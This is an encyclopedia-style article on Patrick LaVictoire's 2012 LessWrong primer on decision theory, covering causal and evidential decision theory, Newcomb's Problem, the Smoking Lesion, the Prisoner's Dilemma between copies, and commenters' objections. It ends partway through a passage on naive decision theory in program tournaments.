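# "Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer" (orthonormal, 2012)

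## The post, its author and the concepts it starts from

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it knows and wants. *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* is a ten-minute introduction to the subject by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire. He published it on 13 March 2012, under the user name orthonormal, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He wrote it for readers of the forum who had been wondering why people there "keep going on about decision theory", and he assumed no training in the subject.

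LaVictoire came from pure mathematics. The Org's *Patrick LaVictoire*, a career profile, lists a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and a visiting post at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit still called the Singularity Institute when the post appeared. Arbital's *Patrick LaVictoire*, a short biography from those years, lists decision theory first among his research subjects. MIRI released his technical report on Löb's theorem around the time of its *2014 in review*. The 2012 post already mentions the theorem, a result about self-referring proofs.

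The post covers five questions: what a decision theory is, what causal decision theory (CDT) is, what goes wrong with it, which theories do better, and why LessWrong should care. CDT tells an agent to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. LaVictoire argues that it does badly in Newcomb's Problem, where an agent chooses between one box and two after an accurate predictor has filled them, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two parties gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do so. He then lists five conditions for a better theory, describes three candidates in a sentence each, and ends with the reasons to care, which concern AI, the reputation of rationality, and ethics. The remarks on evidential decision theory are in the main body of the current text but in an endnote in one stored copy.

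The strength of the complaint depends on how accurately the post describes CDT, and some of the sharpest early comments were about that description.

### Decision theories as algorithms

Orthonormal defines a decision theory as "an algorithm for making decisions". Its inputs are the agent's knowledge of the world and the agent's goals and values, and its output is an action or a plan of several actions. The goals are often built into the algorithm rather than supplied as input, but he treats goals and algorithm as separate in theory. He concedes in an endnote that "decision theory" is also, confusingly, the name for the study of such algorithms.

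His first example is a chess program that takes the position on the board and returns a move. To choose the move, it builds a tree of possible moves and countermoves and evaluates which branches bring it closer to winning. The goal of winning is already part of the evaluation, so it doesn't have to be supplied as an input.

The bacterium *E. coli* can either swim straight ahead with its flagella or tumble at random into a new direction, and it can sense whether the concentration of food or toxin is rising or falling. It tumbles more often when food is getting scarcer or toxin more concentrated. This rule is enough to move it toward food and away from toxin, so it doesn't need a tree of possibilities. LaVictoire thinks humans work out the consequences of many choices and follow evolved heuristics for others.

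This is looser than academic usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the subject as the reasoning that underlies an agent's choices, and an agent as something capable of deliberation, usually a person, which would exclude a bacterium. The commenter jsteinhardt objected to the word "algorithm" for a different reason. A typical decision theory does not specify how to carry out the computation it implies, and that computation is usually infeasible. For chess, it would mean searching the entire game tree.

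LaVictoire also shifts from how things do choose, illustrated by the chess program and the bacterium, to how an ideal agent ought to choose, which is the subject from CDT onward. The post does not mention this shift. *Decision Theory FAQ*, a longer LessWrong introduction that crazy88 and a co-author published in 2013, distinguishes normative decision theory (what an ideal agent would choose), descriptive decision theory (what real agents do choose) and prescriptive decision theory (how real agents could choose better).

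The word "algorithm" still matters, because someone else can run or read an algorithm and so know its output in advance. Both of the post's cases against CDT depend on someone being able to do this.

### Utility, expected utility and dominance

LaVictoire's formal setting has an agent X and other agents, Y1 to Yn, who all choose in private and act simultaneously, as players do in the board game Diplomacy. X has a utility function, which assigns each consequence C a number U(C) for how much X prefers it. These numbers must do more than rank the consequences. X must regard an even chance of a utility of 0 or 10 as exactly as good as a certain utility of 5.

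Utility in this sense differs from money. In an example from crazy88, a person with no money can have $1 million for certain or a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble pays more on average, $1.5 million. But suppose that for this person nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1,000, and $3 million a utility of only 1,500. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,500 = 750, so the certain million, at 1,000, is better. Utility is also distinct from utilitarianism, the moral doctrine. The commenter Giles worried that readers would confuse the two, and LaVictoire answered that he was not talking about utilitarianism anywhere in the post.

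The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. LaVictoire writes that the job "would be simple" if X were alone. X would model the world, estimate how likely each consequence is under each action, calculate the expected utilities and take the action with the highest.

If X treats other agents' choices as ordinary uncertainty, like the weather, those agents may find a way to exploit X. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But a game may have several equilibria, and then finding them isn't enough to determine what X should do. LaVictoire sets the general problem aside and relies on the simpler idea of dominance. One option dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the rest of the world does.

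In his example X and Y are each deciding whether to walk to the zoo. X would be happiest if both went, but X would rather be at the zoo alone than at home. So X should go "regardless of what Y does". (An earlier wording, "whatever Y does", tripped up at least one reader, and LaVictoire changed it.)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a joint trip is worth 10 to X, a solitary one 6, and an afternoon at home 3, and let p be the probability that Y goes. Going has an expected utility of 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, while staying has 3. Going is better for every value of p, so X doesn't need to predict what Y will do. Dominance reasoning isn't always available, because many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no dominated option.

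The dominance principle does not always apply, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. If passing adds 100 units of utility and studying takes away 10, not studying is better by 10 in either case, and so it appears to dominate. But studying also changes his chance of passing. If it raises that chance from 30% to 90%, studying has an expected utility of 80 and not studying only 30. The zoo argument was safe because p was the same whether X went or stayed. crazy88 states the general restriction that the dominance principle is uncontroversial only where the agent's acts are independent of the state of the world, so whether it applies depends on what "independent" means.

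### What makes a decision theory causal

LaVictoire defines CDT by its assumption that an agent's decision is independent of the other players' simultaneous decisions, so X could choose one way or another and "everyone else's decisions would stay the same". This independence assumption, which he goes on to attack, allows dominance reasoning in any game where the players move at once.

The textbook definition starts elsewhere, with the little word "if" in the formula for expected utility. For an act A and possible states of the world S1, S2 and so on:

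EU(A) = P(S1 if A) × U(A and S1) + P(S2 if A) × U(A and S2) + …

In evidential decision theory (EDT), "the probability of S if A" is the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). An EDT agent considers what it should expect on learning that it had chosen each act, and picks the act that would be the best news. CDT uses a causal probability instead. In the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, this is the probability of the statement "if A were performed, S would obtain".

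The two readings agree for the student, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. They differ when something is only evidence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first result doesn't cause the second. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should want to produce good outcomes, not merely evidence of them.

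So the theories all recommend maximizing expected utility. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a recent LessWrong post, separates two questions that forum debates tend to mix: how to score a gamble once its probabilities are known, and which probabilities to attach to each act. EDT, CDT and functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of the theories that LaVictoire favours, score gambles the same way but differ in how they assign probabilities.

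*Decision Theories* doesn't define EDT. LaVictoire gives it two sentences, in which he calls it the "usual" counterpart to CDT and says that it gives the wrong answer in a one-person problem about smoking and is "far less amenable to formalization than the others". The last claim is hard to defend as it stands. Richard Jeffrey published a representation theorem for EDT in 1965, some twenty years before Brad Armendt did the same for CDT. Such a theorem proves that someone with suitably consistent preferences chooses as if following the theory's formula. LaVictoire explains in the comments that to apply EDT, you must decide which class of similar choosers to count yourself among, and he thought nobody knew how to formalize that. This is a fair worry about where the conditional probabilities come from, but it doesn't show that EDT lacks a formal statement.

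The commenter Sniffnoy objected to the description of CDT itself. Sniffnoy wrote that CDT and EDT already differ in the supposedly simple case of an agent on its own, because they interpret differently how likely a consequence is "if it does this action or that". According to Sniffnoy, the difference has nothing to do with the presence of other agents, since neither theory has a concept of them and both treat them as features of the environment.

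LaVictoire granted that EDT differs from CDT in one-person cases, but he thought EDT was plainly wrong there and could not think of a one-person game that CDT gets wrong. He also replied that these theories do not specify how to treat other agents, so each is really a class of theories. A CDT agent X might treat the other player, Y, as an uncertain part of the environment and, knowing little about Y, assign equal probability to each of Y's options. X might instead treat Y as a pure unknown and look for a Nash equilibrium. Both approaches count as CDT, and they will sometimes lead to different actions. He expected the difference to vanish if X and Y can predict each other well.

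The current text therefore describes CDT as a class of decision theories. Philosophers would agree with the label, but they mean that versions of CDT differ in how they represent causation. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, for instance, avoid "if A were performed" statements. Lewis's agent considers each complete hypothesis K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and weights the utility of doing A under K by the probability it assigns to K, so EU(A) is the sum of P(K) × U(K and A). The versions agree in ordinary cases.

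Sniffnoy was right on the main point. Independence of other people's choices is better understood as a consequence of CDT's definition than as the definition itself, since CDT also has distinctive implications when there are no other people. If X and Y choose at the same time and without contact, X's act cannot influence Y's, so the causal probability of Y's act is the same whatever X does. LaVictoire's argument about his two cases needs only this, so the correction doesn't undermine it. However, a reader who takes independence as the definition will be puzzled that CDT and EDT disagree about a lone smoker.

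A second objection led LaVictoire to rewrite the passage, and the current text no longer derives independence from the direction of time. The original argued that a CDT agent lets one event affect the probability of another only if it happens earlier, and therefore treats simultaneous decisions as independent. The commenter timtyler replied that this does not follow. Identical twins' decisions are not independent, even without backward causation, because they both depend on a genetic makeup that was fixed long before. LaVictoire agreed and wrote that independence is "the main assumption itself". He added that the programmer who writes a CDT agent is likewise a past cause of both what the agent does and what a predictor expects it to do.

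The correction left an ambiguity that the exchange exposes. The twins' decisions are statistically dependent, since news of one tells you about the other, but they may still be causally independent, since neither causes the other. CDT treats them as independent only in the causal sense. When orthonormal writes that people's skill at predicting one another "wrecks the independence of decisions", a defender of CDT can answer that prediction removes only statistical independence. Another commenter, A1987dM, noted that a statistical link is not enough to change what one should do: if a gene causes both a habit and a disease, the habit and the gene go together, yet nearly everyone agrees that giving up the habit would be pointless. LaVictoire's reply when pressed by scmbradley makes the real disagreement clearer than the post does. He accepted, as one valid way of distinguishing the theories,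 that CDT allows dominance reasoning wherever choices are causally independent, while the newer theories sometimes do not.

Another commenter, ksvanhorn, thought LaVictoire had created the problem himself. If X knows that another party's decision tracks its own, ksvanhorn argued, the analysis shouldn't rely on an assumption that X knows to be false. It should instead draw an arrow from X's decision to the other party's and maximize expected utility as usual. LaVictoire answered that anyone can see where the arrow belongs in a toy problem, but that it is hard to find a general theory that puts arrows everywhere they belong and nowhere else. When ksvanhorn then wrote out the calculation with conditional probabilities, A1987dM pointed out that this was EDT.

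### Reception and later introductions

The post has a score of 111 on LessWrong and 174 comments, many of them in long disputes about whether CDT has a problem at all. In the top-rated comment, the essayist Scott Alexander praised the treatment of the basics and asked for an equally clear account of the newer theories and their open problems. LaVictoire agreed that the newer theories needed a non-technical introduction and said that no existing post seemed to provide one. Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on those theories, disliked calling them "advanced" and thought them "way too infantile" for the word. Both comments point to the same limit in the primer, which is stronger on CDT, the theory it argues against, than on the theories meant to replace it.

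In June 2026, LessWrong's list of pages linking to the primer had 17 entries, of which 14 were from 2012 to 2014, two from 2017 and one from 2025. Three are the parts of LaVictoire's technical sequel. Five are comments, including two in threads for "stupid questions", and three are meeting notices, the earliest from the day the post appeared. This pattern is typical of a teaching text that people give to newcomers or read before a discussion. The list doesn't cover use outside the forum or show how many people followed each link.

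crazy88 and co-author had a longer run. The FAQ's list has 25 entries, among them MIRI's research guide of 2014 and two posts from 2026. It is also a different kind of document. It covers choice without probabilities, the interpretation of probability and the measurement of utility before it reaches Newcomb's Problem, and it then works through about ten puzzle cases where LaVictoire has two. It defines EDT and CDT by formula and presents at length the usual defence of CDT, that an agent can wish it were another type of agent and still be right to choose as it does. On the newer theories it is narrower, with a section on timeless decision theory and none on the other two that LaVictoire sketches.

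For readers who prefer papers, LessWrong now recommends the 2017 paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, and Nate Soares of MIRI presented FDT to philosophers. They set out EDT, CDT and FDT side by side as three ways of maximizing expected utility, and they state EDT in full, which the primer does not. The primer also doesn't use the name FDT, which came into use years later.

The 2025 link comes from the announcement of a lecture, "Decision Theory in Hindsight", that LaVictoire was to give on 8 April of that year to a reading group at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. LessWrong had more than 500 posts tagged with decision theory by then, and the lecture was to address much the same question as the primer, namely what all that discussion was about. He still recommended the 2012 text to people who planned to come, calling it "a not-half-bad preparation for the evening".

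## Newcomb's Problem and the Smoking Lesion

LaVictoire's first case against CDT is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The version in *Decision Theories* has an honest alien, Omega, that can accurately predict what X would do in hypothetical situations. Omega shows X a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. X can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega has already made its prediction, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that X would one-box. X knows all of this.

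| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the post, X follows CDT, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. X's cousin Z, who does not follow CDT, takes only the opaque box and leaves with $1,000,000.

### Two calculations

The argument for two-boxing is that Omega has already acted, so nothing X does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let q be the probability that the box is full, and treat dollars as units of utility. Unlike the student's decision not to study, X's choice does not affect the odds. One-boxing is therefore worth 1,000,000q, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so X does not need to estimate q.

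The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives another form of the argument in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose X has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and will signal which choice is better for X. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so X can follow the advice without looking at the signal, or even without having such a friend. Expected utility is a method for people who don't know which act is best given all the facts, but Schwarz points out that X does know in this problem.

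The argument for one-boxing uses conditional probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that the opaque box is full given that X one-boxes, and p2 the probability that it is full given that X two-boxes. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p1, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p2 + $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever p1 exceeds p2 by more than 0.001. If Omega is right 90% of the time whichever choice X makes, p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.1, so one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. For a general accuracy a, p1 is a and p2 is 1 − a, and the two options have equal expected value at a = 0.5005.

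That low threshold matters because some readers thought the puzzle too fantastic to count against any theory. The commenter scmbradley argued that the idea of such a predictor is at fault. If Omega bet you $100 that it could predict your breakfast, you would choose something you would never normally eat. As evidence that choices are predictable, LaVictoire noted that people with memory problems tend to repeat "spontaneous" interactions in much the same way. This falls far short of showing that anyone could predict a wary opponent perfectly, but the evidential argument needs only a predictor slightly better than a coin toss.

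Philosophers still disagree even if Omega is infallible. Some think the choice is then simply between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel replies that a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes, because the million was already there.

EDT's preference for one-boxing also has an awkward consequence, which Schwarz credits to Brian Skyrms: an EDT agent may pay a large sum to avoid learning something relevant to its choice. Suppose Omega threatens to show X, an EDT agent, what is in the opaque box unless X pays $100,000. Once X has seen the contents, even EDT recommends taking both boxes, and Omega will probably have predicted that. With a 90% accurate predictor, X therefore expects $101,000 from looking and $800,000 from paying and then one-boxing.

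### Fairness

LaVictoire acknowledges that anyone can invent a problem that punishes rational agents, but he argues that Newcomb's Problem is different because the outcome depends only on which action Omega simulates X taking, "not on what process produced the decision". Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2008, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He contrasted Omega with a hypothetical being that rewards people for having a particular gene, or for listing their options in English and choosing the last in alphabetical order. Omega rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

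This is a good answer to the charge that Omega discriminates against CDT as such, since someone who one-boxes out of superstition gets the million too. But the payoff depends on both what X does and what Omega predicted, and the prediction is already fixed when X chooses. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of FDT, Schwarz writes that causal decision theorists will deny that the standard problem is fair, because an agent's outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which is "entirely outside her control". LaVictoire's condition rules out rewards for a style of reasoning, but it doesn't ensure that everyone who faces the boxes has the same amount of money available.

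### Whether getting rich shows that a choice was rational

The best-known defence of two-boxing is based on the unequal amounts. It comes from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and scmbradley brought it into the comments. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is not the type for whom the predictor leaves a million, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She can admit that she would like to be Irene's type, but then, Joyce writes, "she is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

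According to Schwarz, nearly all one-boxers were choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and nearly all two-boxers between $1,000 and $0. The one-boxers took the smaller of their two amounts and still ended up richer. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

In a later post, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is not evidence for CDT. He adds that comparisons of wealth can also favor CDT, since its followers consistently do better than followers of EDT in a repeated case about the Yankees baseball team.

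Yudkowsky replies that a rational person should never envy someone else's choice alone. Omega rewards the choice to take one box, which Rachel could make too, so his advice is: "Just do the act you envy." She could reasonably envy Irene's genes if Omega rewarded genes instead. He also warns against saying that people who don't jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who do.

The dinner is a weak analogy for Newcomb's Problem because its menu depends on which theory a guest has endorsed, so it fails the test of fairness by LaVictoire that Newcomb's Problem passes. A closer analogy would be a restaurant that set each guest's menu according to which dish it expected the guest to pick from it. But Joyce's defence doesn't depend on the dinner, because by the time Rachel chooses, taking one box can no longer get her Irene's options. Yudkowsky's cliff example doesn't answer this defence,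 since jumping causes the fall and CDT also advises against jumping.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. In J. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the one-boxer Erica accepts that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose well. Causal decision theorists accept that anyone who can bind themselves to one-box before Omega makes its prediction should do so, since this causes Omega to fill the box. They can hold that it is rational to acquire a disposition to one-box even though the resulting act is irrational. The two sides still disagree about whether to judge an act by its results in the situation as it now stands or by the results of being someone who acts that way, and pointing to Irene's money doesn't settle this. David Lewis, a two-boxer, described the problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) as one where irrationality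 is "richly pre-rewarded", and conceded with regret that one-boxers could consistently reject this description.

Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's Problem. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the Newcomb question accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31% toward one, while 31% gave some other answer. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% one. Its author, a one-boxer, calls them "astonishingly wrong". LaVictoire lists one-boxing among his five conditions for a better theory, which most of these specialists would not accept, though a majority among 48 people doesn't prove them right.

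### What "90% accurate" leaves open

LaVictoire originally wrote that the problem "looks much the same" if Omega has a 90% success rate. The commenter gRR objected that the right choice depends on where the errors come from. gRR thought X should two-box if Omega relies on psychological tests that X took in childhood, but one-box if Omega runs a perfect simulation of X and then adds random noise.

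Another commenter, whose account no longer exists, gave an example that gRR preferred to the original explanation. Suppose 10% of people are one-boxers and Omega predicts "two-box" every time. Omega predicts 90% of people correctly, but it never fills the opaque box. Both p1 and p2 are zero, so one-boxing gets nothing, two-boxing gets $1,000, and even EDT recommends two-boxing.

The commenter ksvanhorn answered that "90% accurate" should describe X's own confidence that Omega has predicted X's choice correctly, not Omega's record across the population. That isn't quite enough because, as drnickbone pointed out, someone who has decided to two-box can be more than 90% confident that the Omega in this example has predicted them correctly and still have no reason to one-box. The commenter jimmy gave the condition required for the calculation, which is that Omega must be 90% reliable both given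 that X one-boxes and given that X two-boxes.

If Omega's overall accuracy is high enough, it can be unnecessary to know its separate rates for one-boxers and two-boxers. In jimmy's example, Omega is right about 99.99% of people and 10% of them are one-boxers. Even if every error concerned a one-boxer, Omega would be wrong about only 0.1% of one-boxers, and one-boxing would be worth $999,000. If every error concerned a two-boxer, two-boxing would still be worth only about $1,111.

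jimmy's condition repairs the arithmetic, but it doesn't answer gRR's point about childhood tests. Suppose the tests are 90% reliable for each choice. The gap between p1 and p2 is then the same as with a noisy simulation, so a simple application of EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases. Many people who would one-box against a simulation would not do so against an old test, because the simulation follows the reasoning they are engaged in now and the test does not. For them, the correlation alone was never the reason to one-box.

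LaVictoire accepted the objection and added what he called "a weasel word", so the post now says that the problem "might look much the same". gRR thought that only the version with a perfect predictor was well defined. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue that the usual description fits two different games, with one-boxing best in one and two-boxing best in the other, whether or not the predictor is infallible.

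### An agent that might be a simulation

gRR also argued that CDT itself recommends one-boxing if Omega is perfect. Since Omega is always right, X can assume that it makes its predictions by running a full simulation of X. The simulated X would have the same experiences as the real one, so X can't tell which it is and should give each possibility a probability of one half. If X is the simulation, its choice really does cause Omega to fill or not fill the box.

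The calculation uses ordinary causal reasoning. With probability 0.5, X is the simulation, and one-boxing causes the real X to find $1,000,000. With probability 0.5, X is the real one, and one-boxing costs it $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff, by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. It would still be higher if X thought the chance of being simulated was only slightly more than one in a thousand.

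LaVictoire replied that this depends on X's utility function. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the real world doesn't care which copy of itself brings them about, so the simulated copy will one-box to help the real one. An agent that cares only about pleasure in its own future will two-box, because it gains an extra $1,000 if it is real and the million goes to someone else if it is the simulation. Omega could also simulate an agent with X's decision procedure but different goals. X could then tell from its own goals that it was not the simulation, and under CDT it would two-box again.

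He also pointed out that Omega might predict without simulating anyone, for instance by proving what X's program will output. gRR answered that X only has to think of Omega as a simulator, whatever method Omega actually uses. That works if X doesn't know the method, but not if X knows that Omega uses proofs, because X then knows it can't be a simulated copy.

Another commenter, wedrifid, insisted that an agent that one-boxes either isn't following CDT or isn't facing Newcomb's Problem. gRR's agent does follow CDT, since it acts only on what its choice might cause, but its belief about where it is has changed. LaVictoire thought the result was surprising enough to deserve its own post, but it helps CDT only when the agent has the right kind of goals and thinks it might be inside a simulation.

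### The Smoking Lesion

If one-boxing were all that mattered, EDT would be the better theory LaVictoire is looking for. Apart from the point about formalization, his only objection to EDT is the Smoking Lesion. He names this problem but doesn't describe it, remarking that it "could really use a better framing".

The usual story is that smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion (or, in some versions, a gene) tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Tobacco companies promoted a theory of this kind in the 1950s, hoping that people who believed it would go on smoking. Schwarz works through an example with the following utilities:

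| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 |

Smoking is better by 1 in either column, and it has no effect on which column the agent is in, so CDT recommends smoking. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking, then by EDT's formula smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not smoking is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. EDT therefore seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a condition that the agent either already has or doesn't have.

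The smoking lesion problem has the same structure as Newcomb's Problem, with the lesion in place of Omega's prediction and smoking in place of the extra $1,000. LaVictoire told the commenter RobertLumley that the explanations of why EDT one-boxes and why it refuses to smoke appear to be "isomorphic", so a basic version of EDT must get one of the two problems wrong.

Defenders of EDT dispute the probabilities. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, then an agent who notices a strong desire to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Suppose that, given the desire, the probability of cancer is 0.8 whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is still worth −7, but not smoking is now worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so EDT recommends smoking. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire. Ellery Eells developed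 it in the early 1980s.

Several commenters had similar ideas, and one of them, twanvl, pointed out that the answer depends on how the lesion works. If it changes how much people want to smoke, an agent who knows its own desires can smoke. If it instead changes which decision theory people use, choosing to smoke may still be evidence of the lesion. LaVictoire said he had the first mechanism in mind, with the decision theory fixed. He added that the effect is noisy, so the agent can't be certain from its desire whether it has the lesion. But the defence requires only that the choice provide no further evidence of the lesion once the agent has taken its desire into account. So on LaVictoire's own understanding of the case, an EDT agent that knows its desires should smoke.

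Lewis and John Pollock objected to this defence on the grounds that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a decision theory should advise them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its desires without knowing how they produce its choice, in which case the choice could still give it new evidence. Sobel thought that even where EDT reaches the right answer this way, it does so for the wrong reason. Schwarz, a critic of FDT, is more sympathetic to EDT on this point, and writes that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that the medical cases in which EDT goes wrong would have to be highly unusual.

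Eells used the same reasoning to show that EDT should two-box, which is the greater difficulty for anyone who wants it to one-box. If X's beliefs and desires produced both the choice and Omega's prediction, and X knows what they are, then X learns nothing more about the opaque box from the choice. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever option X takes, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

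One way to separate the cases starts from the Stanford Encyclopedia's point that EDT and CDT may still disagree when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Omega, as LaVictoire describes it, could be such a predictor, because it can predict the outcome of a deliberation that X has not yet finished. The lesion affects only a desire that X can already feel. X's choice would then still be evidence about the million but not about cancer, so EDT would recommend both one-boxing and smoking, the answers LaVictoire wants from a better theory.

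## The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

LaVictoire's second case against CDT needs no alien. Two people work on the same project with different goals for it, and either can advance their own goal a little at a heavy cost to the other's. In an endnote to *Decision Theories* he makes them a writer and an illustrator who have agreed on a compromise for a scene. The writer could secretly change the dialogue, and the illustrator could draw the scene another way. If both do so, the result confuses readers. Each likes their own idea best, then the compromise, then the muddle, and likes the partner's idea least. The writer's utility comes first in each pair:

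| | Illustrator cooperates | Illustrator defects |
|---|---|---|
| Writer cooperates | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| Writer defects | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

LaVictoire used artists instead of the usual two prisoners because ideas of fairness skew people's intuitions about the prisoners, whereas fans of one kind of music rarely mind losing another. "Cooperation" here only means keeping to the deal. As one commenter pointed out, businessmen who form a cartel against their customers are also cooperating in this sense.

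### Why two copies get 30 each

Defecting gains the writer 20 whatever the illustrator does. The writer gets 70 instead of 50 if the illustrator cooperates, and 30 instead of 10 if the illustrator defects. Defection therefore dominates, and a CDT agent X will defect in a single-round game. If the game repeats, X's move can influence the partner's later moves, and CDT may recommend cooperating. If X plays a single round against a copy that has a different goal but the same decision theory, both defect and get 30, though both would prefer 50. X defects even if it can prove that the two decisions will be identical, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's.

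Suppose the partner is less than a perfect copy and matches X's move with probability r, whichever move X makes. The conditional expectations are then:

- cooperating: 50r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 40r
- defecting: 30r + 70(1 − r) = 70 − 40r

Cooperating has the higher expected value when r is above 75%. In Newcomb's Problem, the same kind of calculation favours taking one box once Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is lower there because Omega's million is a thousand times what a one-boxer gives up, while the partner's cooperation is worth 40 to X, only twice the 20 that X gives up by cooperating. A causal decision theorist can accept this arithmetic and still defect, even at r = 100%.

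Z, a variant of X, cooperates with agents that have the same decision theory as Z and defects against everyone else. Two Zs get 50 each. Against anyone else, Z makes the same move as X, so Z does at least as well as X unless other agents treat the two differently. LaVictoire says that Z isn't optimal but doesn't give an example. One example is a partner that has a different theory and cooperates with anyone it predicts will cooperate. Z defects against this partner and gets 30, but could have gotten 50 by cooperating.

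The commenter scmbradley thought it would be even better to defect against a near-copy that cooperates, which yields 70 units of utility. Others replied that the rules of the case exclude this, because a near-copy of a defector also defects. The disagreement over Rachel and Irene is the same, except that the extra gain there is $1,000 instead of 20 units of utility.

scmbradley also suggested leaving the decision theory alone and changing what the agent wants. If the writer gives the illustrator's payoff a weight w, cooperating beats defecting against a cooperator when 50 + 50w exceeds 70 + 10w, and against a defector when 10 + 70w exceeds 30 + 30w. Both conditions require w to be above one half. A writer who cares that much about the illustrator's goals will cooperate under CDT, and another commenter thought evolution had arguably given humans this solution. But the two are then no longer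 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the suggestion explains how people escape such situations without showing what to do in one.

A CDT agent sometimes takes one box because it might be inside a simulation, but supposing that X might be in one doesn't help here either. LaVictoire noted that such an agent still won't cooperate with another CDT agent whose goals are unrelated to its own.

### Does anyone ever face such a case?

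ksvanhorn complained that Omega and mental clones are "highly artificial" and that no human being has ever met either. LaVictoire answered that the rest of game theory is just as artificial, since nobody has ever known their exact payoffs in units of utility. ksvanhorn rejected the comparison: exact payoffs simplify situations that people really encounter, while a game against one's own clone doesn't approximate anything. That seems right as far as it goes.

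LaVictoire's better answer was that people decide whether to trust each other partly by judging how the other person thinks, and that a CDT analysis would call this irrational even when it benefits them. With these payoffs, it would matter only if two strangers matched each other's moves more than 75% of the time, and whether they do is an empirical question. In the later post *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, he admits that the evidence from individuals is poor. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued that people who know they reason alike should cooperate, which he called superrationality, but his experiments with people were discouraging.

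LaVictoire thought organizations or countries that can watch each other's planning were better candidates for this reasoning. He suggested that spies on both sides of the Cold War had allowed an unconscious version of it and so helped prevent nuclear war. This is speculation, and CDT can also explain the restraint, because each government could respond to what the other did.

### A tournament of programs

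Computer programs, unlike people, can have exact copies, and one program can read another. LaVictoire used both facts in *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis*, a technical sequel that he began eleven days after the primer. In Part I, the reader enters a program X in a tournament of one-on-one games against other programs. In each game, each player can read the other's source code and the game's. Programs keep no memory between rounds. Some opponents were written by programmers who want prizes for themselves, some are test cases such as Newcomb's predictor, and some may be exact copies of X, whose winnings don't count for X's programmer.

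LaVictoire calls one obvious design naive decision theory. The program assumes each possible output in turn, deduces the payoff, and chooses the output with the highest payoff. If it can't deduce the payoff for one or more outputs, it falls back on a Nash equilibrium.

This can go wrong even without an opponent. Suppose X gets $1 for output a and $10 for output b. X ought to prove "if I output a, I get $1" and "if I output b, I get $10", and then output b. But it might instead go through these steps:

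1. Prove "I output a."
2. Prove "if I output a, I get $1."
3. Prove "if I output b, I get $0."
4. Output a.

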